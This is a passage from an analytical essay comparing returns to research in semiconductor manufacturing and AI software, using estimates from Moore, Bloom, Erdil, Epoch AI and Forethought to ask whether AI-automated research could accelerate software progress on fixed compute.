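Shrinking components also accounted for only part of the growth in transistor count. *Moore's Law and the Economics of Semiconductor Price Trends* (Flamm, 2004) describes a calculation Gordon Moore made in 1975. Components per chip had risen about 65,000-fold since 1960. Smaller components accounted for a factor of 32, larger chips for a factor of 20, and what Moore called "cleverness" for the remaining factor of about 100. Much of the cleverness came from removing wasted space from the layout. Moore thought it could contribute no more than another factor of four, so he slowed his forecast from doubling every year to doubling every two years.

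Larger chips kept adding to transistor counts after 1975. Transistor density doubled only about every three years until the mid-1990s, according to *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography*. It then doubled about every year and a half until the early 2000s, and about every two years after that. In total, density doubled about 19 times between 1971 and 2014, while transistor count doubled 21.5 times. Given the same 18-fold rise in research effort, density doubled about 4.5 times for each doubling of effort.

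### Room to improve

The industry also started far from any physical limit. In 1974 the current in a typical commercial transistor crossed a channel about 5 micrometres long, and Dennard and colleagues made working transistors with channels of 0.5 micrometres. Making transistors ten times shorter and narrower fits a hundred times as many into the same area, which is 6.6 doublings of density. At one doubling every three years, the industry would need about 20 years to reach that density in commercial chips.

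In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) had already concluded that two failures would mainly limit how small transistors could get: the thin insulating layer would break down, or current would flow through a transistor that should be off. Dennard's laboratory had made working transistors a tenth as long as commercial ones, so commercial transistors could become at least ten times shorter before either failure occurred.

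Until the 1990s, chip makers also printed patterns coarser than their optical equipment could resolve. They reduced the spacing between features by about 20% every two years, roughly as fast as the optics improved. In the mid-1990s they sped up to 38% every two years, until their patterns were as fine as the optics could resolve at the start of the 2000s.

Room to improve allows β to stay low through many doublings, but it can't produce a high return by itself, because a field may be far from its limits and have no easy way of approaching them. Chip makers had a known recipe for the next transistor, and for a long time no physical limit forced them to abandon it. They have less room now. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) estimates that energy efficiency can improve only about another 200-fold, or fewer than eight doublings, with the current type of circuit.

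### The cost of factories

Bloom and colleagues' series covers the research budgets of chip companies and equipment makers but not the cost of factories. A new generation of transistors needs a new or refitted factory as well as new ideas. The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* cites Rock's law, an industry rule that the cost of a factory doubles every four years, and reports a price of $275 million for one of ASML's latest printing machines.

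Doubling every four years means growing by about 17% a year. Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by the skilled wage, which grew by about 4% a year. Doing the same here leaves growth of about 13% a year, nearly twice the 6.8% growth of research effort.

Suppose the pace of progress depends on research with exponent 1 − w and on plant with exponent w, so that doubling both doubles the pace. The combined input then grows at (1 − w) × 6.8% + w × 13%. Dividing the 35% growth in transistor count by this rate gives the return when both inputs double. Multiplying that return by 1 − w gives the return to research alone.

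| Exponent on plant, w | Growth of combined input per year | Return when both double | Return to research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.8% | 5.1 | 5.1 |
| 0.1 | 7.4% | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| 0.25 | 8.4% | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 9.9% | 3.5 | 1.8 |

If w is 0.25, measuring against research budgets alone gives a return of 5.1, but doubling those budgets with the same plant would eventually give only 3.1 doublings. Omitting any growing input inflates the estimated return to research alone, but it inflates the estimated return to all inputs together only if the omitted input grew faster than research.

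These numbers are only illustrative, because Rock's law describes the cost of a single leading plant, while total spending also depends on how many plants companies build, and because the right value of w is unknown. The productivity-based return of about 2.5 largely avoids these problems, since the productivity figures already subtract the growth of factory capital.

Intel's own figures, which Flamm reproduces, suggest that the omission matters. Between 2002 and 2014, the area of a transistor fell about 25-fold, but the cost of processing each square millimetre of silicon rose 2.5-fold. The cost per transistor therefore fell only about ninefold. That is 3.2 doublings in transistors per dollar, compared with 4.6 in transistors per square millimetre. Flamm suspects that Intel took some of the figures from a long-run trend, because they show exactly the same reduction in area for five generations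 in a row.

In earlier decades, chip makers helped keep costs down by periodically moving to larger wafers, the discs of silicon on which they print chips. Each move sharply reduced the cost per unit of area. The last move, to 300-millimetre wafers, came around 2002. The industry expected 450-millimetre wafers about a decade later, but no company had introduced them by 2017.

### Optics, materials and public money

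Shrinking also relied on lasers, lenses, light-sensitive coatings and new materials. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* credits copper wiring, stretched silicon crystals and better insulators with helping transistors work at lower voltages and higher speeds. Some of the research behind these advances took place outside the companies that Bloom and colleagues counted. Erdil and colleagues list spillovers from neighbouring fields and better scientific equipment among the inputs that estimates of r can easily miss.

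Governments also paid for some of the work. In the late 1970s, Japan began its VLSI Projects, a series of research programmes funded jointly with its chip makers. Flamm suggests that the projects may have lowered the cost of processing wafers in the early 1980s. The United States responded in 1987 with SEMATECH, an industry consortium with a budget of $200 million a year. The Defense Department provided half of that budget, and company accounts don't include its share.

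These omissions probably distort r less than omitting factories does, because total research grew much more slowly than the cost of factories.

### Learning from production

When a factory starts making a new chip, many of the chips have defects. The share of good ones, called the yield, rises as workers and engineers gain experience. Higher yields make each good chip cheaper. In Moore's original analysis, falling yields limited the number of components on a chip, so higher yields can also raise the transistor count.

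Yield cannot exceed 100%, however. Raising it from 10% to 100% multiplies output by ten, which is 3.3 doublings. Computing per dollar doubled about 37 times between 1970 and 2018, so better yields can account for only a small part of that growth. Experience may have contributed more in other ways, for example by showing engineers which steps to change in the next process.

The published returns for chips don't separate these gains from the results of research. Bloom and colleagues, Davidson and *GATE* all relate progress to research with no separate term for production, and Flamm holds yield constant when he calculates long-run costs. The correction for experience therefore remains a guess. It should be smaller for transistor density than for computing per dollar, because making more copies of a chip lowers its cost but doesn't shrink its transistors.

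### Computers in chip design

The computer industry has always been the largest market for chips, and chip makers used computers for their own engineering. Flamm calls this a self-reinforcing process, because cheaper computers made it cheaper to model and design the next generation of chips.

Chip makers came to depend heavily on software to print circuit patterns. Light blurs and distorts patterns that are small relative to its wavelength. From about 2000, companies used software to predict the distortion and draw the opposite distortion into the mask, the stencil that the light shines through. Over the following years, these computed patterns, together with special masks and carefully shaped illumination, roughly doubled the useful resolution of optical printers, which can make chips four times as dense.

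This kind of feedback raises r by lowering the β that researchers observe. Suppose that effective research effort is the number of researchers multiplied by A^s, where s measures how much better chips help the research. With λ at 1, the law of motion becomes:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−(β − s)) × I

If β is 0.5 and s is 0.3, the technology behaves as if β were 0.2. The return is then 5, compared with 2 if the researchers had kept their original computers. An economist who sees only budgets and transistor counts can't tell whether chip ideas were easy to find or whether they were hard to find but the tools kept improving.

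The tools did not improve fast enough to hold down the cost of design. Flamm cites estimates that designing an advanced chip cost less than $30 million in 2004, $170 million in 2010 and $270 million in 2014. Each designer could handle far more transistors than before, but the number of transistors grew faster. This suggests that s was well below the level needed for the loop to sustain itself.

### Industry roadmaps

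A new generation of chips needs new printers, masks, coatings and factory equipment at about the same time, and one late component can delay all the others. Through the 1980s, Moore's law served as an informal timetable. Companies planned to keep to it because they expected their competitors to do so.

The American industry made the timetable explicit in 1992 with its first national technology roadmap. Chip makers and their suppliers agreed on dates for each new technology and concentrated research on the parts most likely to delay the rest. Industry associations from the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took part in a later, international version.

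The pace then increased. New manufacturing generations had arrived about every three years, and the 1994 roadmap kept that interval. But the next generation came a year early, and the 1997 roadmap adopted a two-year interval that lasted until 2014.

It is hard to say how much of this the roadmaps caused. Flamm points out that South Korean and Taiwanese firms were putting more pressure on American companies at the time. Intel also had reason to hurry, since it was about three years behind memory chip makers in 1991 and caught up only in 1997. The spare resolution in printing equipment also made faster shrinking possible. When the 1999 roadmap called for a return to three years between generations, companies ignored it and brought out the next one after two, which suggests that the roadmap did not fully control the pace.

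The effect on r depends on what coordination changed. If it stopped companies from duplicating work as research expanded, it raised λ and therefore r. If it gave all research a one-time 50% speedup, it raised only the constant θ and left r unchanged. In that case, density growth would jump from 23% a year to 35%, so density would double every two years instead of every three, and growth would then slowly fall back. With β at 0.2, half of the extra growth would be gone after about 11 years.

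A one-time gain can still distort the measurement of r. The faster pace would eventually add about three doublings of density, and a simple estimate would attribute them to the growth in research spending. Removing them from the transistor count lowers r from 5.2 to about 4.5.

### Growing demand

Semiconductor manufacturing grew from 0.04% of American GDP in 1958 to 0.77% in 1997. The Chip Letter describes the growth as a cycle in which better chips create a larger market, which pays for the research and factories needed for the next generation.

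The cycle depended partly on cheaper transistors. The Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Semiconductors* (2026) dates the end of rapid cost declines to about 2012. Intel's figures show transistor costs still falling in 2014, but companies that bought their chips from contract manufacturers complained of rising costs. Nvidia and AMD skipped one manufacturing generation for their graphics chips and waited five years to move to the next. Customers have since paid more for performance and energy efficiency, and demand from AI companies has been especially strong.

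Demand explains how the industry could afford so much research, but not why each doubling of research achieved so much. If research effort had stayed at its 1971 level, the law of motion (with β at 0.2 and λ at 1) implies that the transistor count would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of three-million-fold. Growth would have slowed from 35% a year to about 9%, but the return would still have been 5.

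Demand can still raise the measured return to research indirectly. Customer spending paid for larger factories and longer production runs, which the research series leaves out. Some of the resulting progress therefore appears in the estimates as a return to research.

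## Chess engines, solvers and AI models: software returns near or above 1

Central estimates of the return to software research run from about 0.8 to 3.5. They are mostly lower than the estimates for chips, and much less certain because the data are worse. Economists who study chips have four decades of company accounts. The best software records come from a chess program, and for most kinds of software, researchers have only an average rate of progress and a rough count of the people working on it.

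### Stockfish

The developers of Stockfish, the open-source chess program, publish how much new versions raise its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. To turn ratings into efficiency, Erdil and colleagues used the fact that a chess program also plays better when it has more computing power. They treated a gain of ΔE rating points as equivalent to multiplying the available computing by:

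exp(ΔE / 143)

Under this rule, doubling the computing adds 99 points, so a version that plays 99 points better on the same computer could match its predecessor with half the computing.

They measured research effort in experiments rather than people or hours, counting the tests completed each day on Fishtest, the platform where the project tests proposed code changes. This gives daily data on effort to compare with about 255 dated measurements of strength.

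Fitting the law of motion to these data gave a β of 0.48, a λ of 0.39 and a return of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Doubling the number of tests would speed up progress by about 31%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by about 28% if the number of tests stays the same. With the same β but no duplication, the return would be 2.1 instead of 0.83.

A return of 1 is just over one standard error above the estimate, so the data don't rule it out. The conversion from ratings adds uncertainty. If a doubling of computing added 80 points instead of 99, the same rating gains would represent 1.24 times as many doublings, and r would be 1.02.

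The simple ratio of growth rates greatly overstated Stockfish's return because the program was improving faster than the growth in testing could sustain. At a return of 0.83, that growth would eventually support efficiency gains of only about 19% a year, roughly a third of the actual rate.

Unlike the data for the American economy, the Stockfish data provide some evidence that research effort has any effect. A model in which testing has no effect fits significantly worse than one in which it does. When Erdil and colleagues fitted both models to the first 80% of the record, the model with an effect assigned the remaining 20% about 16 times the probability that the other model did. They consider this evidence weaker than they would like. Developers may run more tests when they see a promising opportunity, so progress and testing could rise together without testing being the cause. This could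 bias the estimate in either direction.

Epoch AI puts more weight on its Stockfish estimate than on its other software estimates because the data are better, and calls the result weak evidence against runaway progress. Another advantage of the chess estimate is that it measures efficiency by the computing needed to run the program, which is close to what the threshold of 1 requires. But a program for one board game may be a poor guide to research on general AI systems.

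### Four fields with one growth rate each

Erdil and colleagues also estimated returns for computer vision, reinforcement learning, logic solvers and linear programming. Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. Logic solvers decide whether a list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Linear programming finds the best plan under limits such as a budget or a factory's capacity.

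For each field, they had one average growth rate for efficiency and no record of how progress varied from year to year. They measured research effort by counting the authors in OpenAlex, a database of academic papers, who had published on the subject. The table gives their results, except for the doubling times for authors, which are calculated from the ratios.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubles every | Authors double every | Ratio of growth rates | Median r (90% range) |
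|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 13 months | 1.45 | 1.4 (0.8–2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 18 months | 1.66 | 1.6 (0.5–3.7) |
| Logic solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 8.3 years | 4.17 | 3.5 (1.3–6.9) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 9.5 years | 1.51 | 1.1 (0.2–3.1) |

One growth rate can't determine β, λ and the general pace of research, so Erdil and colleagues used Bayesian statistics. They began with a prior, a spread of values they considered possible before seeing the data, and gave more weight to values that fitted the observed growth rate. Their prior for r had a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37.5. The data narrowed this range considerably, even though they had only one observation per field.

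The prior still affects the answers. In linear programming, the growth rates alone give a return of 1.5, but the median estimate is 1.1. Erdil and colleagues found that their method tends to attribute slow progress partly to diminishing returns, and that the result is sensitive to the pace they assume in advance. With one observation, they also could not check whether the law of motion described the field correctly. If the ratio of growth rates overstated the return for computer vision as much as it did for Stockfish, the return would be about 0.5 instead of 1.4.

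The highest estimate, for logic solvers, has the weakest foundation. It relies on a two-year doubling time, which Erdil and colleagues derived by combining a 2020 study's conclusion that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware with the usual two-year doubling time of Moore's law. The solver estimate therefore resembles the chip estimates largely because it uses the same rate of progress. Solvers improved much faster than this on some kinds of logic problem and much more slowly on others.

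Forethought also gives a rough estimate for algorithms in general. In a survey of many families of algorithms, the median rate of improvement on large problems was 28% a year. American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by around 7% a year between 1970 and 2014, so the ratio of the two rates is about 4. However, most programmers don't invent algorithms, and close to half of the families had barely improved. Forethought advises treating this estimate with particular caution.

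### Estimates for language models

Eth and Davidson of Forethought started from these results and judged that the current return for AI software was probably between 1 and 4. They said preliminary work at Epoch AI had found a return for language models at least as high as the one for computer vision. They also made two upward adjustments, each of which could be up to a factor of two.

The first adjustment accounts for improvements beyond better training, such as fine-tuning a finished model on particular tasks, connecting it to other software, or making it run faster. The second accounts for new abilities. A language model that can follow instructions may be far more useful than one that can't, even if both need the same computing power, and measures of efficiency largely miss this gain. Eth and Davidson reduced the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a scenario where compute stops growing.

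Davidson later worked through the adjustments one at a time with Thomas Houlden. Their median estimate is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The table shows how they reached it.

| Adjustment | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Multiply by 2 | Efficient training also produces more capable AI systems | 2.8 |
| Multiply by about 1.45 | Developers improve models further after the main training run | 4 |
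| Reduce by a quarter | Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Multiply by 9/16 | Researchers no longer gain access to larger computers | 1.7 |
| Subtract 0.5 | Returns fall as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The factor of 9/16 comes from two studies of image recognition. Efficiency doubled every 9 months in Epoch AI's study, which includes gains that appeared only as models grew, but every 16 months in a study by OpenAI that held performance fixed. For the last step, Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could improve by about ten orders of magnitude before reaching physical limits. If r falls evenly from 1.7 to zero over that range, it drops by 0.17 with each tenfold improvement. They subtracted 0.5 to account for progress up to about 2030.

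The upward adjustments multiply the return by about 2.9 and the downward ones divide it by about 3.4, so the final estimate is close to the starting point. Each adjustment is a judgement and several are large, so this agreement isn't independent support for a return slightly above 1. Davidson and Houlden treated equal proportional changes within their range as equally likely, which gives about a 58% chance that r is above 1.

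### How fast AI software is improving

Estimates of r for language models depend heavily on how fast their software is improving, and recent estimates differ enormously. An earlier Epoch AI study found that the compute needed to train a language model to a given level halved about every eight months (95% range: 5 to 14 months), nearly a threefold gain in efficiency each year. Since r is proportional to the growth rate, a halving time of 5 months implies a return 2.8 times as high as one of 14 months, for the same growth in research.

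Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a 2026 article by Anson Ho, argues that threefold progress a year is too conservative an estimate. Ho's best guess is about tenfold a year, including improvements made after the main training run, with an 80% range from twofold to fiftyfold. Estimates in the studies he reviewed range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold, including error margins.

The estimates vary partly because companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Benchmarks also become too easy within a few years, so researchers struggle to compare old models with new ones. Some studies track the least compute that reaches a given score, which can leave only a few models on each trend line. Others fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho used that method in earlier work and assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given time. He now calls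 this assumption clearly false and accepts that it may have made his estimate much too high or too low.

A simpler comparison gives a lower estimate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored much better than GPT-3 on a broad test of knowledge, although both were trained with the same amount of compute. Ho calculates that this implies twofold to fivefold progress a year.

To see what these numbers mean for r, suppose that efficiency is growing sixfold a year instead of threefold while research effort grows as before. The return is proportional to the logarithm of the annual gain, so it rises by:

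ln 6 / ln 3 = 1.79 / 1.10 ≈ 1.63

This is an increase of 63%, enough to raise a return of 0.7 above the threshold.

A rough estimate of research effort turns the other growth rates into returns. Cunningham and colleagues recommend averaging the growth of researchers and compute according to their shares of spending. They cite estimates that staff at leading AI companies have grown twofold to threefold a year, that the world's total computing power from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold, and that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If staff numbers grow 2.5-fold and compute accounts for the other two thirds of spending, research effort grows by:

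(1/3) × ln 2.5 + (2/3) × ln 3.3 ≈ 1.10

This is a threefold increase each year. The table divides the growth of efficiency by this rate.

| Growth of efficiency per year | Source of the figure | Return r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | Pre-training at small scale | 0.4 |
| 2-fold | Low end of Ho's range | 0.6 |
| 2.5-fold | Pre-training at large scale | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | Pre-training, as in most estimates of r | 1.0 |
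| 3.5-fold | All stages of training | 1.1 |
| 10-fold | Ho's best guess | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | High end of Ho's range | 3.6 |

Pre-training is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

Uncertainty about efficiency alone therefore puts the return between about 0.4 and 3.6. The true uncertainty is wider because the growth of research effort is also a guess. The chip figure covers the whole world rather than just AI companies' experiments, and the staff figures include people who don't do research. A field that triples its research effort every year may also be far from balanced growth.

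These returns assume that compute and staff grow together. They don't show what would happen if only the number of researchers increased.

### Training compute and running costs

Most of the AI figures measure the compute needed to train a model, but the threshold of 1 concerns how much research work a given amount of computing can deliver once the model exists. Halving the compute needed for training doesn't by itself let a company run more copies of the model. The reinforcement learning estimate is even less directly related to the threshold, because it measures how much practice a system needs rather than how much computing it uses.

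Training and running efficiency have improved at similar rates where researchers have measured both. OpenAI found that the compute needed to run image recognition at a fixed level of performance fell 18-fold between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months. Training efficiency doubled about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For language models, one informal analysis found that the cost of running a model of given ability had halved every 3.6 months since late 2021, but this figure also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins. Forethought estimated that both kinds of efficiency double about every six months, or quadruple each year.

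Companies can also use an efficiency gain to train a better model instead of a cheaper one. If doubling training efficiency makes a model as useful for research as doubling running efficiency twice would, the return measured in research work is twice the return for training. This is why Davidson and Houlden's table includes its first factor of two. They based that factor on small machine learning experiments, which suggested 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. Neither source involves AI systems doing AI research, so the factor could easily be wrong.

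### Who and what counts as research

Counting authors leaves out the computers they use for experiments. If those computers improve quickly, total research effort grows faster than the number of authors, so the return to people and computers together is lower than the published estimate.

Author counts can also make the return look too low. For computer vision, Erdil and colleagues counted only authors whose papers also concerned deep learning, the use of large neural networks. Few people worked on both in 2012, so their number grew very quickly. A broader count would include people whose ideas contributed to the field before they joined it, and would probably grow more slowly. Researchers also borrow ideas from other fields. Many language models use shortcut connections between layers, a technique that computer vision researchers made popular, but a count of papers on language would leave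 out the research behind it.

Spending figures would help only if they were adjusted with the right price index. Bloom and colleagues divide chip research spending by wages, but AI companies spend much of their money on compute, whose price falls quickly. Suppose that two thirds of a company's spending goes on compute and total spending triples in a year, while compute becomes 30% cheaper and wages rise by 5%. Dividing all spending by wages would give 2.9-fold growth in research effort instead of the true figure of about 3.7-fold, which would make the return look about 26% too high.

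Better training data are another missing input. Ho thinks improvements in data may account for most of the measured progress in AI software. Companies spend billions of dollars on specially prepared data and training environments. They also use existing AI systems to produce training material for new ones. An early example was DistilBERT, a smaller language model trained to imitate BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's performance and took 3% as much compute to train, but this was possible only because BERT had already been trained.

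### Gains that grow with scale

Some improvements save proportionally more compute in larger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025) compared the Transformer, the design behind most current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In the results that Epoch AI reproduces, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient when training used 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continued to 10^23 operations, the Transformer would be more than 20,000 times as efficient.

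A single invention can therefore look like years of steady progress. Between the two measured points, the advantage grew about 2.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If that trend continued and companies used four times as much training compute every year, the measured efficiency of the largest models would rise about 1.8-fold a year even if researchers discovered nothing new. Dividing a threefold annual gain by this amount would leave 1.7-fold, and the return in the earlier calculation would fall from 1.0 to about 0.5.

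This is an extreme case, since it attributes the whole trend to one design change and relies on a very long extrapolation. The experiments used at most 10^18 operations, 100,000 times fewer than the scale at which the advantage reaches 20,000. Ho also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale. He thinks the net effect on the case for runaway progress is unclear, because faster measured progress strengthens the case but dependence on scale weakens it.

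### Comparison with chips

Most estimates of research returns for software are below the range of 2.5 to 5 for chips, mainly because research effort has grown faster in software. Software itself has improved at least as fast as chips. The table uses continuously compounded rates, and its last column is the rate of improvement divided by the growth rate of research effort.

| Technology | Growth of technology per year | Growth of research effort per year | Ratio |
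|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor count, 1971–2014 | 35% | 6.8% | 5.1 |
| GPU computing per dollar, 2006–2022 | 28% | 5.4% | 5.2 |
| GPU computing per dollar, Nvidia's research only | 28% | 14% | 2.0 |
| Logic solvers, 1997–2018 | 35% | 8.3% | 4.2 |
| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 11% | 7.3% | 1.5 |
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 92% | 64% | 1.45 |

Computer vision improved more than three times as fast as GPUs, but its number of authors grew about twelve times as fast as cumulative chip research. Some of this contrast comes from how researchers are counted. The computer vision estimate covers a young field from its beginnings, much like a chip estimate that covers only Nvidia or Intel. Those narrower counts give chip returns of 2 to 2.5, not far above the 1.45 for computer vision. A fair comparison would need a count of AI research as broad as the one for the chip industry.

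Transistor density and software efficiency also can't be compared directly because their units differ, but computing per dollar and running efficiency are close equivalents. Forethought compares its range of 1 to 4 for software with Davidson's estimates of 5 to 7 for computing hardware and concludes that the two are comparable. That seems generous to software, because the upper part of the software range depends on adjustments for new abilities and later improvements, while the chip estimates include no similar adjustment for the new uses that better chips made possible.

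### Measuring the return by experiment

More statistical work on the existing data may not narrow the range much, so some researchers argue that experiments are now the best way to make progress. Ho wants the comparison of old and new model designs repeated at larger scales, with separate tests of better data and of improvements made after pre-training. For example, researchers could train old and new designs on both old and new data to see how much of the gain comes from design and how much from data. If most of it came from data, a growing supply of automated researchers might help less than the measured rate of progress suggests, unless they could also produce better data.

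Another proposal is to give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much each team improves an algorithm. This would show how far progress depends on experiments. It would also avoid a problem with Stockfish, where promising ideas may attract more testing. A related experiment would check whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. If they do, researchers can learn more from small experiments.

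Randomly varying team sizes could measure λ, which growth rates alone can't separate from β. To measure β, an experiment would have to hold a team and its compute constant while the software improved. After one doubling of efficiency, the team should progress at 71% of its original pace if β is 0.5 and at 50% if β is 1. Efficiency may double within six months, so a trial could in principle detect this difference in a year or two. In practice, the team would also learn from discoveries made elsewhere, and a few lucky breakthroughs could hide the trend.

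AI companies could narrow the range without any experiments by publishing more of their records. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models since 2024, separate counts of researchers and engineers, and spending on experiments. They found no public data on how much compute companies use to run AI systems that assist with research. Companies are also better placed to run experiments, because testing an improvement at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and few other organisations can afford that much.

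## Whether AI software research could meet the same conditions

Chip researchers started far from any physical limit and knew of a change that improved several things at once. They could measure whether it had worked, and their equipment, factories and outside knowledge kept growing. AI software research has some version of each advantage. Its weak point is compute, because researchers need it for experiments and a software intelligence explosion by definition happens with a fixed stock of it.

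### Room for improvement

Forethought roughly estimates that AI software could become about 12 orders of magnitude more efficient before it reaches its limits. That is slightly more than computing per dollar improved between 1970 and 2018, and it would take about 25 years if efficiency tripled every year. Davidson and Houlden assumed ten orders of magnitude. Both figures are guesses. Hoeneisen and Mead worked out which physical failures would stop transistors from shrinking, but nobody has done the equivalent for learning algorithms.

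The main evidence for a high limit is the human brain. Forethought says the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably need orders of magnitude more computation to train than a brain performs by adulthood. The brain is therefore similar to the tiny transistors in Dennard's laboratory, which proved that something much better than the commercial product could work. But Dennard also published instructions for making his transistors, and there are none for making a brain. The comparison with the brain also ignores whatever evolution built into it before birth.

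Many algorithm families barely improved over several decades, which suggests that some software has much less room to improve. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the philosopher Toby Ord, adds that the best possible neural network may fall far short of the best possible algorithm, and that the available training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills.

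The starting return matters as much as the distance to the limit. If the return starts at r₀ and falls evenly to zero over N orders of magnitude of improvement, it reaches 1 after N × (1 − 1/r₀) orders of magnitude, and progress then stops accelerating. With 12 orders of magnitude available, a starting return of 1.2 gives accelerating progress for only 2 orders of magnitude, a 100-fold improvement. A starting return of 2 would give 6, a millionfold improvement.

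### Improvements that help everywhere

Under Dennard's rules, a smaller transistor was also faster and used less energy. Similarly, an AI company that halves the compute needed for training can use the saving to train a larger model, which usually performs better on many tasks at once. Gains from different sources also multiply. Forethought cites an analysis in which a single technique for improving a finished model often raised performance in a particular domain as much as using five times the training compute, and occasionally as much as using 100 times.

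However, AI researchers have no equivalent of Dennard's recipe. The nearest thing is the scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves with the compute used to train it. Companies can use these laws to predict how a larger model will perform, so the laws are a recipe for using more compute, but not for getting more out of the compute researchers already have.

Progress can also stall when AI systems improve only part of the software. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with two processes whose computing costs add up. If each accounts for half the cost and AI systems make one of them ten times as efficient, the total cost falls to 55% of its old level, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. Even if that process became free, efficiency would only double. This "growth spurt" ends unless the systems can also improve the other half. Some components also have little room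 to improve. For example, a program that already runs at 50% of its theoretical maximum speed can never become more than twice as fast.

### Checking whether an idea worked

A chip engineer can measure a transistor's size, speed and power. Some AI research has equally clear tests, such as how quickly a program runs or how accurately a model predicts text. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI systems should help most where such tests need little compute, and less with new model designs, which take more compute to check. Recent models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours for an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

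Even a clear test doesn't guarantee a high return. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had AI agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human contributors could still gain another 1% for about $2,500 of labour. The agents' cost curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence about AI research in general, but it shows how quickly a system can run out of ideas it can find.

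General ability is much harder to measure. Ord points out that the same progress can look exponential on one reasonable scale and linear on another. A chess program's Elo rating, for example, is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. Some scores could become infinite for a system that is still less intelligent than a person. METR's time horizon measures the length of task that a system can complete, so a perfectly reliable system would have an infinite horizon even if it lacked abilities that the tasks don't test.

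A software intelligence explosion requires only the abilities used in AI research, so it could begin while AI systems were still bad at other work. But if those abilities include judging which hard-to-test ideas deserve a large experiment, the lack of a good measure would hinder the research itself.

### Compute and labour in fixed shares

The condition for chip design also applies to AI software. Let s be the exponent on labour in research effort, and 1 − s the exponent on compute for experiments. If AI systems do all the labour on a fixed stock of chips, labour rises in proportion to software efficiency, A, while compute for experiments stays the same. Progress then accelerates if:

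s × r > 1

Here r is the return when labour and compute grow together. With λ set at 1, the table shows the smallest s that produces acceleration, and how the length of each doubling changes when labour's share is a third or two thirds.

| Return r | s must exceed | Each doubling if s = 1/3 | Each doubling if s = 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.83 | impossible | 83% longer than the last | 45% longer |
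| 1.2 | 0.83 | 41% longer | 12% longer |
| 2.5 | 0.4 | 5% longer | 17% shorter |
| 5 | 0.2 | 9% shorter | 28% shorter |

Whether the return was 2.5 or 5 hardly mattered when AI labour was the only input. But if labour's share is a third and compute is fixed, progress accelerates in a technology with a return of 5 but not in one with a return of 2.5.

A third is a reasonable first guess for s, because salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a model. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its budget efficiently, each input's exponent equals its share of spending. If an input's share differed from its exponent, the company could get more research for the same money by moving some of it from one input to the other.

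At that share, the return must exceed 3. If research effort triples every year, as in the earlier calculation for language models, software efficiency would have to improve more than 27-fold a year to give a return that high. Ho's best guess is tenfold, and only the top of his range exceeds 27-fold. On these assumptions, a software intelligence explosion on fixed compute looks unlikely.

The result is less discouraging for Davidson and Houlden's median return of 1.2. They had already reduced it by a quarter to allow for fixed compute, so multiplying it by s counts that limit twice. Without their reduction, the median is about 1.6 and s must exceed about 0.6 instead of 0.83.

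Today's spending share may also be a poor guide to research by machines, because a laboratory that suddenly had a thousand times as much labour would organise its experiments differently, which could raise or lower labour's exponent.

### When labour can't replace experiments

In the formula with fixed shares, more labour always helps, even if compute never grows. In practice, that depends on how well labour can substitute for experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage rise in the ratio of compute to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to compute. Fixed shares imply an elasticity of exactly 1.

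If the elasticity is below 1, effort has a ceiling. With an elasticity of 0.5 and starting shares of one third and two thirds, the formula is:

effort = 1 / (1/(3 × labour) + 2/(3 × compute))

Both inputs start at 1, so effort also starts at 1. As labour grows without limit, the first term in the denominator goes to zero and effort approaches 1.5. The table compares this case with two others with the same starting shares and fixed compute.

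| Increase in labour | Effort, elasticity 0.5 | Effort, elasticity 1 | Effort, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 1.43 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| 100-fold | 1.49 | 4.6 | 16 |
| 10,000-fold | 1.50 | 22 | 1,156 |

Once effort stops rising, progress slows if ideas are getting harder to find (any β above zero), even at a return of 5. If the elasticity is above 1, labour eventually accounts for nearly all of the research input, so s approaches 1 and the condition returns to r > 1.

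Automation could increase labour enough to make these differences decisive. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a leading model could run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and within a few years many millions. But the increase might be much smaller at first. If a system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million copies would do the work of only a few thousand experts.

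### Evidence from four AI companies

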